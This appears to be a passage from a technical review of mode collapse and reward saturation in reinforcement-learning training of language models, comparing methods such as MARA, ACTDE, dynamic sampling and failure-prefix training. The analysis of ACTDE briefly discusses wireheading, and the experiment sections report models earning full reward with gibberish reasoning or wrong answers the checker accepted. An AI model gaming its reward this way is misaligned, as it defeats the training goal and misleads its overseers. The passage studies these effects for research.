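*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common settings, even a perfect optimizer with unlimited computing power and no exploration problems would put nearly all its probability on one kind of answer. When the KL penalty is weak (small β), small differences in reward become large differences in probability. When rewards are equal, the collapse comes from the reference model's own preferences. If the reference model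 prefers one right answer to another by 1,000 to 1, so does the optimal policy, and lowering β doesn't change that ratio.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer keeps some probability. Every answer does keep some probability, but one in 10⁴³ is too small to matter in practice when sampling from the model.

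When rewards are equal, though, the optimum keeps whatever imbalance the reference model had, so "designed to collapse" is too strong. In the prime example, that imbalance is an 80/20 split, which is much more even than the 30-to-1 policy that the plain gradient reaches at a 99% success rate.

In a small experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to answer either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The optimum would have kept the original model's odds. Unless that model almost never answered 2, these runs favored one answer far more than the optimum would, which fits the drift better than the formula. Any runs that settled on 2 went against the original model's preference, most likely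 because of chance early in training.

Their remedy, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), changes the rewards so that the optimum itself is balanced. It takes every answer whose reward exceeds some threshold and picks as an anchor, z, the one that the reference model finds most likely. Each good answer y then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left(\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right)$$

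Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. In the prime example with β = 0.04, the anchor, 23, still gets a reward of 1, while 29 gets 1 + 0.04 × ln 4, or about 1.055. This bonus exactly cancels the reference model's 4-to-1 preference for 23, so the new optimum gives each prime a probability of about one half.

In the experiment with 1 and 2, many of the MARA runs ended close to an even split while earning nearly full reward. The gains on open-ended tasks were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on chat data with a learned reward model, then counted how many distinct kinds of response it gave to creative prompts. The model averaged 4.0 kinds with GRPO and 4.1 or 4.6 with MARA, depending on the type of KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA did not improve a measure of how much the responses differed in meaning. When they trained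 a model to propose drug molecules, MARA found 4% to 13% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but some of those differences were within the spread between runs.

### Why training can miss the optimum

Dymetman offers two reasons why a policy might collapse even though the KL-penalized optimum would keep all the right answers. One is that it may be hard or even impossible for the network to represent the filtered model, which keeps the right answers in their original proportions and drops all the wrong ones. Giving one memorized answer every time is easy. As β shrinks, a small gain in success rate outweighs any loss of variety, so training favors the easy policy.

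Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot directly match the last token to the first. With a β of 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, where copying the previous token satisfies the rule. With a β of 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

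The policy's limited memory explains the first of these results but not the second. The same network can represent a policy that splits its answers among 000, 111 and 222 in the original model's proportions. That policy is always correct, just like one that always answers 000, but it has a smaller KL penalty, so it scores higher at any β. Gradient ascent from the original model must therefore have missed a better solution.

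The paper's other reason for collapse covers such cases. Dymetman repeated the experiment with a policy that could see both earlier tokens and could represent the filtered model, and it still collapsed when β was small. Early in training, the steep gain from more correct answers moved the policy into a region where one answer dominates. Starting training from a solution found with a larger β greatly reduced the collapse.

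Suppose the policy in the prime example, with a 99% success rate and odds of 30 to 1, is trained with a KL penalty toward the starting policy. With a β of 0.04, the penalty pulls the odds back about 73% as hard as the reward pushes them apart. With a β of 0.001, it pulls only about 2% as hard. The penalty could eventually become the stronger of the two, since the reward's push weakens as the remaining errors disappear, but the run may well end first.

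Dymetman also suggests changing the measure of distance. The usual KL divergence can stay finite when the policy leaves out some right answers, but the reverse divergence, from the filtered model to the policy, grows without limit as the policy's probability for any right answer approaches zero. Minimizing this reverse divergence would keep the policy from dropping 29, but it requires samples from the filtered model or a good approximation to them. It can also lower accuracy when the network can't represent the filtered model. In the three-token experiment, the best policy by this measure was correct only 39% of the time.

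### Limiting how much one reward can teach

In the online post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn question whether a policy should keep changing in response to a reward it has already learned to expect. They propose that each kind of reward should produce only a finite total update.

The main example is a model that completes the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. The two words start out equally likely, and the model's estimate of the reward starts at zero. After each attempt, the estimate changes to the reward just received. The model first produces "wedding", which earns more than the estimate and so becomes more likely. It then produces "party", which earns less than the new estimate of 1 and so becomes less likely. The estimate drops to 0.5, so the next "wedding" exceeds it and becomes more likely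 again. After four attempts the probability of "wedding" is 88%, and it keeps rising toward 100%.

Their alternative, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), compares each reward with the reward expected from that action. The first time the model outputs "wedding", that word's logit rises by 1, and the first time it outputs "party", that word's logit rises by 0.5. After that, both rewards match their expected values, so learning stops with odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favor of "wedding".

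In this simple setting, ACTDE adds each action's reward to its starting logit. This gives the KL-penalized optimum with a β of 1, so it has the same weaknesses. In the prime example, it would keep 23 four times as likely as 29, but the success rate would stop at 73%. Larger rewards would raise that limit and magnify any differences between rewards.

Turner hopes that limited updates would reduce the damage from badly specified rewards, such as a high score whenever a response mentions weddings. The post's other example is wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal. Eating pizza earns 10, wireheading earns 100, and the policy already wireheads 99% of the time. Ordinary training would keep pushing that toward 100%, while ACTDE stops short of it. The post gives the stopping point as 99.98% wireheading, but ACTDE's own rule implies a far smaller chance of pizza than 0.02%,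 less than one in 10³⁹. Limiting updates therefore gives little protection once the policy has found a shortcut with a much larger reward.

Einhorn tested the idea on a small transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting, and PPO learned it immediately. ACTDE usually alternated at first but then drifted back toward mixed play, and its results were inconsistent across ten trials. Turner and Einhorn leaned toward thinking it was converging on random choice, in which case it had preserved variety by losing what it had learned. They did not get to compare the two methods on a language model. Turner also noted that later evidence made RLHF seem less responsible for mode collapse in language models than it had seemed when Turner first worked on the idea.

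Several commenters disputed the diagnosis. One argued that the value estimate was jumpy only because the learning rate was 1, and that the real problem was too little exploration, since a policy should become nearly certain only after trying every action often enough. Turner replied that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate.

The commenter is right that the jumps are unnecessary. With a perfectly accurate estimate, "wedding" would still beat the average every time, and its probability would still approach 100%. More exploration would not prevent this, because "wedding" really earns more. It also would not keep training from dropping 29 in the prime example, because that calculation already uses exact averages over every possible answer.

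The same commenter asked whether preserving variety is desirable once the best action is known, since nobody wants a system that keeps offering a slap in the face as an alternative to ice cream. Turner answered that reward is a tool for shaping how a model makes decisions, not a statement of what is best, and that a model can learn to reason correctly without endless reinforcement.

That doesn't answer a related objection, that training should rule some actions out completely. A commenter imagined a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for potentially injuring a coworker. If the two actions start out equally likely, ACTDE would leave odds of about 24,000 to 1 against the dangerous one, which is still too risky in a warehouse that handles thousands of boxes a day. A larger penalty would fix this case, but only if the designer knew in advance which actions needed one.

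## Training experiments: what models do after the reward reaches its maximum

A model that has mastered its training problems gets almost no reward-based signal from them. Further training then has little effect in some experiments, but in others the model keeps improving or gets worse.

### Two thousand steps on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained models on a single question. The question gives the pressure on a sail at one wind speed and asks what wind speed would produce a different pressure on a larger sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key gives 12.8. Before training, their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, usually reached the cube root, and it answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6%.

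The trainer made 128 copies of the question and drew eight rollouts for each copy, so every step used 1,024 attempts at the same problem. Training accuracy saturated before step 100. The run continued to step 2,000, and the score on MATH-500 kept rising:

| Training step | MATH-500 score | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0% | 60% |
| 20 | 53.8% | 84% |
| 60 | 69.8% | 97% |
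| 500 | 70.4% | 97% |
| 1,300 | 72.2% | 97% |
| 1,860 | 74.0% | 94% |

The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. A run on a different problem, from geometry, gained 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call these gains post-saturation generalization.

After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts, the model's answers to the training question mixed the correct calculation with long stretches of unintelligible text in several languages. They still earned the reward because the checker evaluates only the final answer. The model's answers to test questions stayed readable and accurate.

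### Where the late signal comes from

Wang and colleagues attribute the late learning to the entropy bonus in their training objective. The bonus keeps the policy's outputs varied, so it occasionally fails a problem it has mastered, and each failure creates a group with unequal rewards. At a success rate of 99.9%, a group of eight contains a failure less than 1% of the time, but with 128 groups per step, about one group per step still produces an update. In that group, GRPO penalizes the lone failure heavily. They confirmed by measurement that the reward-based gradient did not vanish after step 100.

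They also removed parts of the objective one at a time. The reward term alone brought the model to 71.8% on MATH-500, and adding the entropy bonus brought it to 75.6%. Without the entropy bonus, the model improved little after step 150. Weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every update, made no significant difference. That distinguishes the result from "grokking", in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later starts to generalize, usually with help from weight decay.

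They conjecture that the one mastered problem limits exploration. The entropy bonus pushes the policy toward new ways of reasoning, and the reward penalizes those that make it fail a calculation it could already do. This fits one of their comparisons, in which the model stayed accurate for 2,000 steps with the reward, but with the entropy bonus alone its score rose to 63.4% within 20 steps and soon fell to zero as the outputs became random. The gibberish is also consistent with the conjecture, since the reward restrains only the final answer and the bonus can still scramble everything before it.

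The answer the model learns to give also matters. Changing the key to 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes guessed, still saturated training accuracy, but MATH-500 accuracy reached only 57.0%. Reliably rewarding a wrong answer was worse than giving no reward, since a key the model could never guess gave 64.4%.

### How much of the gain comes after saturation

The late improvement is real but small. By step 60, the model had made 33.8 points of its eventual 38-point gain on MATH-500. The remaining 4.2 points amount to 21 problems, and even this somewhat overstates the improvement, because step 1,860 was the best of the checkpoints saved every 20 steps.

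Much of the early improvement also had little to do with mathematics. About 40% of the original model's responses to MATH-500 ended in repetition, which could prevent it from giving a final answer. In another run on the sail problem, Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer the checker could read, right or wrong, and the score still rose to 65.4%. The version that rewarded correct answers reached 72.8% at its best overall checkpoint. They also put the sail problem and a worked solution in the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B as an example, and its score rose from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. Training that model on the problem instead raised its score to 79.2%, so these models evidently had most of the ability already.

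In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the gains before and after saturation separately. They defined the saturation step as the first update at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in that run, so a run whose reward levels off at 70% also counts as saturated. They trained on as few as eight problems, chosen because the model solved each one sometimes but not always.

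Trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated at step 302, after gaining 29.7 points on MATH-500. The best later checkpoint added 1.5 points. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model, saturated at step 55 after gaining 10.8 points, and the table lists its later gain as −1.9. The paper defines this gain as the improvement from the saturation checkpoint to the best checkpoint from that point onward, including the saturation checkpoint, so it can't be negative. The calculation presumably left out the saturation checkpoint, in which case every later checkpoint was worse.

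Training on 2,048 problems instead of eight made little difference to the scores at those steps, so the early gains did not depend much on having more data. But the later gains were not always negligible. On a set of algorithmic puzzles called Quantum Lock, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained 10.1 points by step 29, its saturation step, and up to 7.1 more afterward.

### Learning or memorizing

Rahman and colleagues first tested whether Llama saturated so much sooner because its answers lacked variety. For each question, they drew 16 answers and had a language model group them by line of reasoning. Llama's answers to the eight mathematics problems were more varied than Qwen's, even after Llama's reward had saturated.

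Rahman and colleagues then had a language model judge whether the reasoning in each response supported its final answer, which they call faithfulness. For example, a response that factors 360 incorrectly but still reaches the correct answer of 24 would be unfaithful. In mathematics, a much smaller share of Llama's correct responses than of Qwen's had faithful reasoning. The researchers conclude that Llama was memorizing answers, while Qwen was learning methods it could apply elsewhere.

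Their experiment with false answer keys supports this. They replaced some correct answers in the training set with the model's most common wrong answer to each problem. Llama's training reward in mathematics hardly changed as the share of false answers grew, so it learned those about as easily as the true ones. Its accuracy on new problems fell once half the answers were false. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers false.

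Faithfulness works less well as a general explanation. Nearly all the models were highly faithful in science, and Qwen and Llama were similarly faithful on the graph puzzles. The variety among only the faithful answers matched the ranking in all three subjects. This measure is plausible, but Rahman and colleagues tested it on few models and calculated it from only eight questions at a time. Different judge models also agreed only moderately about which answers were faithful.

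Another weakness in the comparison between Qwen and Llama is that Qwen's gain may have come partly from tidier output. In the one-problem experiments, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only for readable answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.4 points, almost exactly what Rahman and colleagues saw before saturation. The two teams tested the model differently, so the match may be a coincidence. But Llama had less to gain this way, since only about 2% of its responses ended in repetition.

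Two other results support this. Up to saturation, Llama's average gain per update was about twice Qwen's, and its pass@16 on MATH-500 rose by 18.8 points, compared with 2.6 for Qwen. Qwen's small gain suggests that it could already solve most of those problems in 16 attempts and mainly became more reliable. But Llama did worse on unfamiliar subjects. Training on mathematics lowered its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, by 4.3 points, while Qwen's score rose by 12.6.

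Rahman and colleagues tested whether preparing a model before reinforcement learning could change the outcome. They used the base version of Llama3.2-3B, which has had no instruction training. They first trained some copies on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained every copy on solutions to the same 43,500 problems, either with full reasoning or with only the final write-up.

The copies trained on full reasoning took longer to saturate, reasoned more faithfully and improved more on new problems. Extra training on mathematical text strengthened the effect but could not replace the reasoning examples. So the early saturation wasn't a fixed trait of the Llama architecture. But the experiment doesn't show that faithfulness caused the delay, because training on long worked solutions also changes a model's knowledge, the length of its answers and its initial success rate, and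 any of these could delay saturation.

### Reasoning that ignores the question

One of their runs shows how badly a model can do while earning full reward. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on science questions and rewarded it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. By step 846, it gave a final answer of 0 to two unrelated questions. One asked how much sucrose to dissolve in water, and the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams before answering 0. All its sampled responses agreed on 0, so each earned the maximum reward.

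In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler failure, which they call template collapse, in agents (models that act over several turns in an environment). The agent's reasoning still varies between attempts but no longer depends on the task. For example, it might alternate among several stock openings, such as "Let me consider each option carefully," using each one equally often for every task.

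Policy entropy can't detect it. If X is the task and Z the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The first part, I(X;Z), is the *mutual information*, which measures how much you can tell from the reasoning about which task prompted it. The second, H(Z | X), measures the variety among attempts at the same task. Suppose there are four equally common tasks and four stock lines of reasoning. A policy that picks a line at random for every task has a mutual information of 0 and an entropy within each task of ln 4, or 1.39. A policy that gives each task its own line has a mutual information of 1.39 and an entropy within each task of 0, so the total is the same. Someone who measured only entropy within tasks would prefer the first policy, even though it ignores the task.

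Exact mutual information is impractical to calculate for long texts, so *RAGEN-2* estimates it from the training batch. For each piece of reasoning, the trainer computes the probability the model assigns to it given its own task and given every other task in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the task, the probability should usually be highest given its own task. If the reasoning were a pure template that ignored the task, this would happen only 1 time in 64 in a batch of 64 tasks.

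Across runs with different training settings, the best version of this estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the correlations for entropy ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. Mutual information also fell before success did, so it may be useful as a warning. But the correlation is modest, and some of it may come from the settings themselves, because one of the settings that varied was a filter designed to improve both mutual information and success.

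### What fills the gap when the reward signal fades

*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to a change in which terms dominate the gradient. The researchers sorted tasks into six groups by how much the reward varied among attempts at the same task. The gradient from the reward was larger where the reward varied more, as theory predicts, but the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus was about the same size in every group. These two terms therefore dominate the update on tasks with little reward variation. The paper argues that they push the reasoning toward templates because they apply equally to every task.

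This part of the explanation is weaker than the measurement. The KL penalty has the same strength on every task, but it pulls the policy toward the reference model's output, which depends on the task. The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause, since it rewards variety of any kind. But in the experiments, varying the strength of both terms changed the variety of the reasoning much more than its dependence on the task. If these terms were the main cause, weakening them should have restored that dependence. Random noise in the reward gradient might explain the drift instead.

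To test the role of reward variation directly, they trained four copies of Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. Each copy learned only from one quarter of the puzzles in each batch, ranked by reward variance:

| Puzzles used for updates | Success rate | Mutual-information score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
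| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

Reward variance clearly matters here, but the result is much weaker evidence about mastery. Without filtering, the agent never solved more than 12.9% of the puzzles, so the low-variance puzzles were probably almost all ones it failed every time. An agent that learns nothing from repeated failure may well fall back on stock phrases, but that doesn't mean an agent that always succeeds will do the same.

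The proposed remedy is to rank the tasks in each batch by reward variance and update only on the top ones, keeping just enough to account for 90% of the batch's total variance. The trainer skips the rest completely, including their KL and entropy terms. With PPO and Qwen2.5-3B, the best success rates were:

| Task | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9% | 28.9% |
| FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice) | 67.0% | 77.9% |
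| MetaMathQA (mathematics questions) | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 97.9% | 97.9% |

Filtering helped most on the tasks where the agent succeeded least, and it made no difference to the best score on Countdown, the task closest to saturation. This doesn't prove that saturated tasks are harmless, because Countdown had little room for improvement and a best score would not show a later decline. With GRPO, filtering lowered the best FrozenLake score by 3 points. *RAGEN-2* reports that filtering works poorly when reward variance is similar across tasks, because it then discards useful data.

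Another comparison complicates the case for mutual information. It kept every Sokoban puzzle but used only the best and worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. So a policy can get better at a task while its reasoning, by this estimate, becomes much less specific to it.

### Accuracy that collapses late

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report a more dramatic failure. They trained Qwen and Phi models on thousands of problems using five methods: GRPO, its variants DAPO and GSPO, and GRPO with each of two penalties for drifting from the reference model. With every method, test accuracy first improved and later dropped abruptly.

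They attribute the drop to a loss of strategies. They count two rollouts as the same strategy if an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond similarly to updates from other rollouts. On MATH-500, these groups roughly matched what a person would call different solution methods. Their argument combines two theorems. The first is that training soon puts nearly all of a question's probability on one strategy. The second is that accuracy must fall if training leaves the model with fewer than a minimum number of usable strategies.

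The first theorem matches the drift toward the likelier answer in simple softmax policies. The second theorem is harder to accept as a general rule, because a policy that always factors the number can answer every divisor question correctly. It also assumes that different questions rarely share an answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails on GPQA, where every question has the same four answer choices, and that concentrating on one strategy need not cause a collapse there.

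They also derive a warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index:

$$\mathrm{MEI} = \frac{\left\|\sum_i v_i\right\|^2}{\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}$$

Here vᵢ is the direction of change in the network's raw output scores that would make rollout i more likely. The index is about 1 if these directions are unrelated and 16 if they are the same for all 16 rollouts in a group. The researchers set the alarm at 1.013, based on models that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. In a GRPO run, the index crossed that level early in training, well before accuracy fell, so it provides early warning of the collapse but is little help in predicting when it will happen.

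The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. First, another language model generates four solution methods for each training problem, and the trainer samples a separate group of rollouts for each. Then a penalty discourages any method from gaining probability faster than the others, but allows them all to gain together. On the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with the best of five other training methods, a difference of about four problems out of 30. The gap in pass@128 was much larger, at 32.6 points. Generating solution methods without the penalty brought little or no improvement, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the methods in balance.

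These results don't tie the collapse to saturation, because accuracy can also decline while the reward still has room to rise. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 problems. Its training accuracy had not saturated after 2,000 steps, but its test scores stopped improving after about step 1,000 and then began to drop. In the same experiment, a model trained on a single problem kept improving for longer, even though its training accuracy had saturated.

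### Why the results differ

The clearest disagreement is about whether Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B keeps learning once it has mastered its training problems. The two experiments used the same model and GRPO, but otherwise differed considerably:

| | Wang and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 1 | 8 |
| Updates | 16,000 | 496 |
| Rollouts per update | 128 | 512 |
| Entropy bonus | Yes | No |
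| Late gain on MATH-500 | 4.2 points (after step 60) | 1.5 points (after step 302) |

Run length alone could explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues made eight updates per step, so the entire shorter run had as many updates as their first 62 steps. It had as many rollouts as their first 248 steps. By either count, the shorter run ended before most of the slow improvement in the longer run.

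The entropy bonus could account for the rest, and there is direct evidence for this. When Wang and colleagues removed it, their model improved little after saturation, as in the shorter experiment. But tripling the bonus lowered the best MATH-500 score from 74.8% to 73.6%, and they warn that too large a bonus can make training unstable.

The choice of model matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on the sail problem with the entropy bonus, and its MATH-500 score rose from 41% to a peak of about 46%. Almost all of their Llama runs began to deteriorate before step 200, including those trained on more problems. Rahman and colleagues found a similar early peak in the same model without the bonus. So the bonus may prolong learning in a model with strong mathematical training, but it did not prevent Llama's early decline.

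Training on more problems helped in some cases. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the long reasoning of a larger one, began to get worse after about 100 steps of training on one problem. With 4 or 16 problems, it kept improving for longer. Wang and colleagues suspect that models like this need more examples to keep training stable, but they did not test why.

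## Training experiments: getting models to learn again from problems they already solve

A model that solves a problem in nearly every attempt may have nothing left to learn from it. Or it may still be able to learn from failures so rare that training almost never samples them. Several teams have tried to find out which is true by changing the attempts, the rewards or the starting point, then checking whether the model improves.

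### Discarding solved problems

The simplest approach is to leave solved problems out of each update. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, introduced *dynamic sampling* to do this. The trainer samples groups of rollouts for more problems than it needs, discards every group whose rollouts all succeeded or all failed, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The number of all-correct groups kept growing during training, so without this step each update would have depended on fewer and fewer problems. With dynamic sampling, the model reached the same performance sooner.

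The discarded groups would have contributed no reward-based update anyway. In a run with no KL penalty or entropy bonus, dynamic sampling therefore leaves the average direction of training unchanged. It acts like a larger batch, making each update less noisy. (The filter in *RAGEN-2* does more, because it also removes the KL and entropy terms.)

This weakens two criticisms of the method. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the method biases training toward problems of middling difficulty, but plain GRPO has the same bias, since it learns nothing from the zero-advantage groups that the method removes. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that on hard problems the method teaches the model to avoid wrong answers more than to repeat right ones, but for any single problem, removing these groups changes only the size of the average update.

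The main drawback of dynamic sampling is that it requires generating more samples. Training *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a model for Chinese school mathematics, took up to 3 to 9 times more samples for each batch. Whether dynamic sampling beats plain GRPO can also depend on whether the comparison fixes the number of rollouts or the number of updates. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B over six mathematics benchmarks after training. Plain GRPO scored 31.1%. Dynamic sampling scored 30.6% with the same number of rollouts and 32.9% with the same number of updates, which took about 2.5 times as many rollouts.

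### Starting from a mistake

Kim and colleagues tested the opposite idea, that solved problems still have something to teach but the failures are too hard to reach. They took the 2,147 MATH problems that their model had nearly always solved but had failed at least once, and picked one wrong attempt at each. They then built a new training set:

1. Cut the wrong attempt after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length.
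2. Have the model continue 32 times from each cut, and record how often it still reaches the right answer.
3. Keep the opening, or *failure prefix*, whose success rate is closest to 50%.
4. Train the model to continue from that opening, with the usual reward for a correct final answer.

On the divisor problem, a wrong attempt might factor 360 correctly but then multiply the exponents 3, 2 and 1 without first adding one to each. If the cut comes right after that step, the model is about to answer 6 and earns the reward only if it corrects the mistake.

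The change makes failures common. At a 97% success rate, about 61% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no failures, while at a 50% success rate almost every group contains both successes and failures.

Kim and colleagues compared this with several other training sets, using five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9% |
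| The 2,147 solved problems | 40.7% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |
| The solved problems with failure prefixes | 44.5% |

The important comparison is between the third and fifth rows, where the problems were the same. Changing where the attempts began raised the gain from 0.1 to 3.9 points.

The half-point lead over new problems means little because the prefix did not count toward the limit of 8,000 tokens per response, while the limit sometimes cut off the longer answers that the medium-difficulty problems needed. Kim and colleagues' method scored 44.3% when they counted the prefix, and training on the medium-difficulty problems scored 44.4% when they raised the limit for those problems to 12,000 tokens.

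Where the wrong attempts are cut also makes little difference. Aiming for a success rate of 25% gave 44.2%, aiming for 75% gave 43.9%, and cutting every wrong attempt in half gave 44.3%.

These results show that solved problems can still be useful training material. They don't quite show that the model had more to learn from the original task, because continuing from a bad start is a different task. To test what the models had learned, Kim and colleagues had them continue from the first 30% of wrong attempts at 131 questions from MATH-500. Accuracy fell by 12.0 points for the original model, 6.5 for the model trained on failure prefixes, and 16.9 for the model trained on medium-difficulty problems. The two best training sets therefore produced models with similar benchmark scores but different abilities to recover from a wrong start.

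Training on failed openings also made the model worse at continuing correct ones. Given the first 30% of a correct attempt, the original model's accuracy rose by 20.0 points to 70.3%, while the failure-prefix model's rose by only 12.1 points to 65.5%. Every opening in the failure-prefix model's training set came from a failed attempt, so it may have learned to depart from good openings too.

Mixing failure prefixes with the 2,898 MATH problems that the model had not yet mastered also reduced the benefit. The average fell to 42.3%, even though training on those problems alone raised it to 41.7%. Failure prefixes made up only 43% of the mixture, and Kim and colleagues suspect that many of the added problems soon became saturated and diluted the training set.

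Progress on the failure prefixes leveled off after about 600 updates, and another 600 on the same set never raised the average above 44.5%. Kim and colleagues then trained on fresh failures from the improved model, which raised the average to 45.0%, as one would expect if the model had little left to learn from the old prefixes. But 45.0% is the peak of a run, and the half-point gain is no larger than the differences among versions of the method in the first round.

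### Forcing varied attempts

Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Too Correct to Learn*, tried to produce failures by changing how the model's words are sampled. Their method, constrained uniform top-K sampling (CUTS), takes the five most likely next tokens, drops any with a probability below 3%, and picks among the rest with equal probability. It uses ordinary sampling for the first five tokens so that the response starts sensibly. Suppose the model is partway through a response to the divisor problem, and the next word could be "factor" (90%), "list" (6%) or "use" (3.5%). Ordinary sampling would choose "factor" 90% of the time, but CUTS would choose each word a third of the time.

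In the full method, Mixed-CUTS, each group has eight ordinary rollouts and eight CUTS rollouts, and GRPO compares all 16. If all 16 are correct, a pass/fail reward scores them equally, so GRPO gets no learning signal. The paper wrongly says that contrast between the two halves restores the signal even when every solution is correct, though its own derivation depends on some of the CUTS rollouts failing.

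The reported gains are large. Qwen3-4B solved 41.7% of the 2025 AIME problems after training on MATH with Mixed-CUTS, compared with 26.6% after training with plain GRPO. Qwen3-1.7B solved 28.1% with Mixed-CUTS and 22.8% with plain GRPO.

These gains may not have come from solved problems. Liang and colleagues trained on the whole MATH training set, so varied sampling could have found rare successes on problems the model usually failed. The experiment also switched off the Qwen3 models' "thinking" mode, which is for long reasoning. With that mode on, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.1% on the same exam before this training. Responses peaked at over 1,800 tokens with Mixed-CUTS and leveled off near 1,200 with GRPO, so the training may mostly have brought back an ability the model already had.

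Harder problems helped more than varied sampling did. When Liang and colleagues trained the same model on the harder DAPO-17K dataset, plain GRPO reached 54.1% on the exam, and Mixed-CUTS added only 1.9 points.

### A larger signal with no more information

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, isolated solved problems more strictly. They trained only on about 4,300 MATH problems that the original model solved in all eight rollouts, and compared ways to restore a learning signal.

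One was *zero-padding*, which adds imaginary rewards of 0 when the trainer computes the group's average and standard deviation. With two added zeros, a group of eight correct rollouts has an average reward of 0.8, so each rollout gets an advantage of +0.47 instead of 0. With eight zeros, the advantage is +0.97.

On Qwen3-4B, padding with zeros performed worse than plain GRPO. Plain GRPO averaged 38.7% over eight benchmarks, while padding with one, two, three or eight zeros gave 36.6%, 32.9%, 35.9% and 32.4%. The untrained model had scored 35.8%. On Qwen3-1.7B, however, padding with three zeros gave 30.7%, compared with 28.9% for GRPO.

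Zero-padding reinforces every correct rollout equally, much as training without a baseline does. Once the policy always succeeds, these updates cancel on average and leave only random drift, which grows with the size of the advantage. If the policy still fails occasionally, the updates push it toward success, but only weakly.

Much the same applies to RL-ZVP, the method Le and colleagues propose. In an all-correct group, it gives each token an advantage proportional to the policy's entropy at that point. That entropy depends on the preceding text, not on which token the policy picks next, so the updates again cancel on average for a policy that always succeeds, apart from a side effect of dividing by response length.

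RL-ZVP nevertheless beat GRPO by 2.8 points on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 5.2 points on an 8-billion-parameter one. But it also penalizes groups in which every answer is wrong, and the larger model initially solved only about 2% of the problems in each batch, so learning from failures may account for much of that model's gain. RL-ZVP added only 0.1 to 0.3 points when *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tested it with a different training setup.

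He, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* that imaginary rewards do help. Their imaginary rewards lie between 0 and 1, but because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, padding an all-correct group with halves is equivalent to padding it with zeros. The two methods are therefore very similar on all-correct groups. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, padding only those groups raised the average MATH-500 score over five runs from 58.6% to 60.8%. Padding only the all-wrong groups raised it to 63.2%.

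One possible reason for the disagreement is that only about 15% of the groups in their GRPO runs were all correct, so useful updates from other problems could outweigh the drift. Their baseline also looks weak. In the one-problem experiments described earlier, the same model reached 65.4% on MATH-500 when it was rewarded for any readable answer, right or wrong. He and colleagues' GRPO training also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, from 80.2% to 49.8%.

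### Wrong solutions written on purpose

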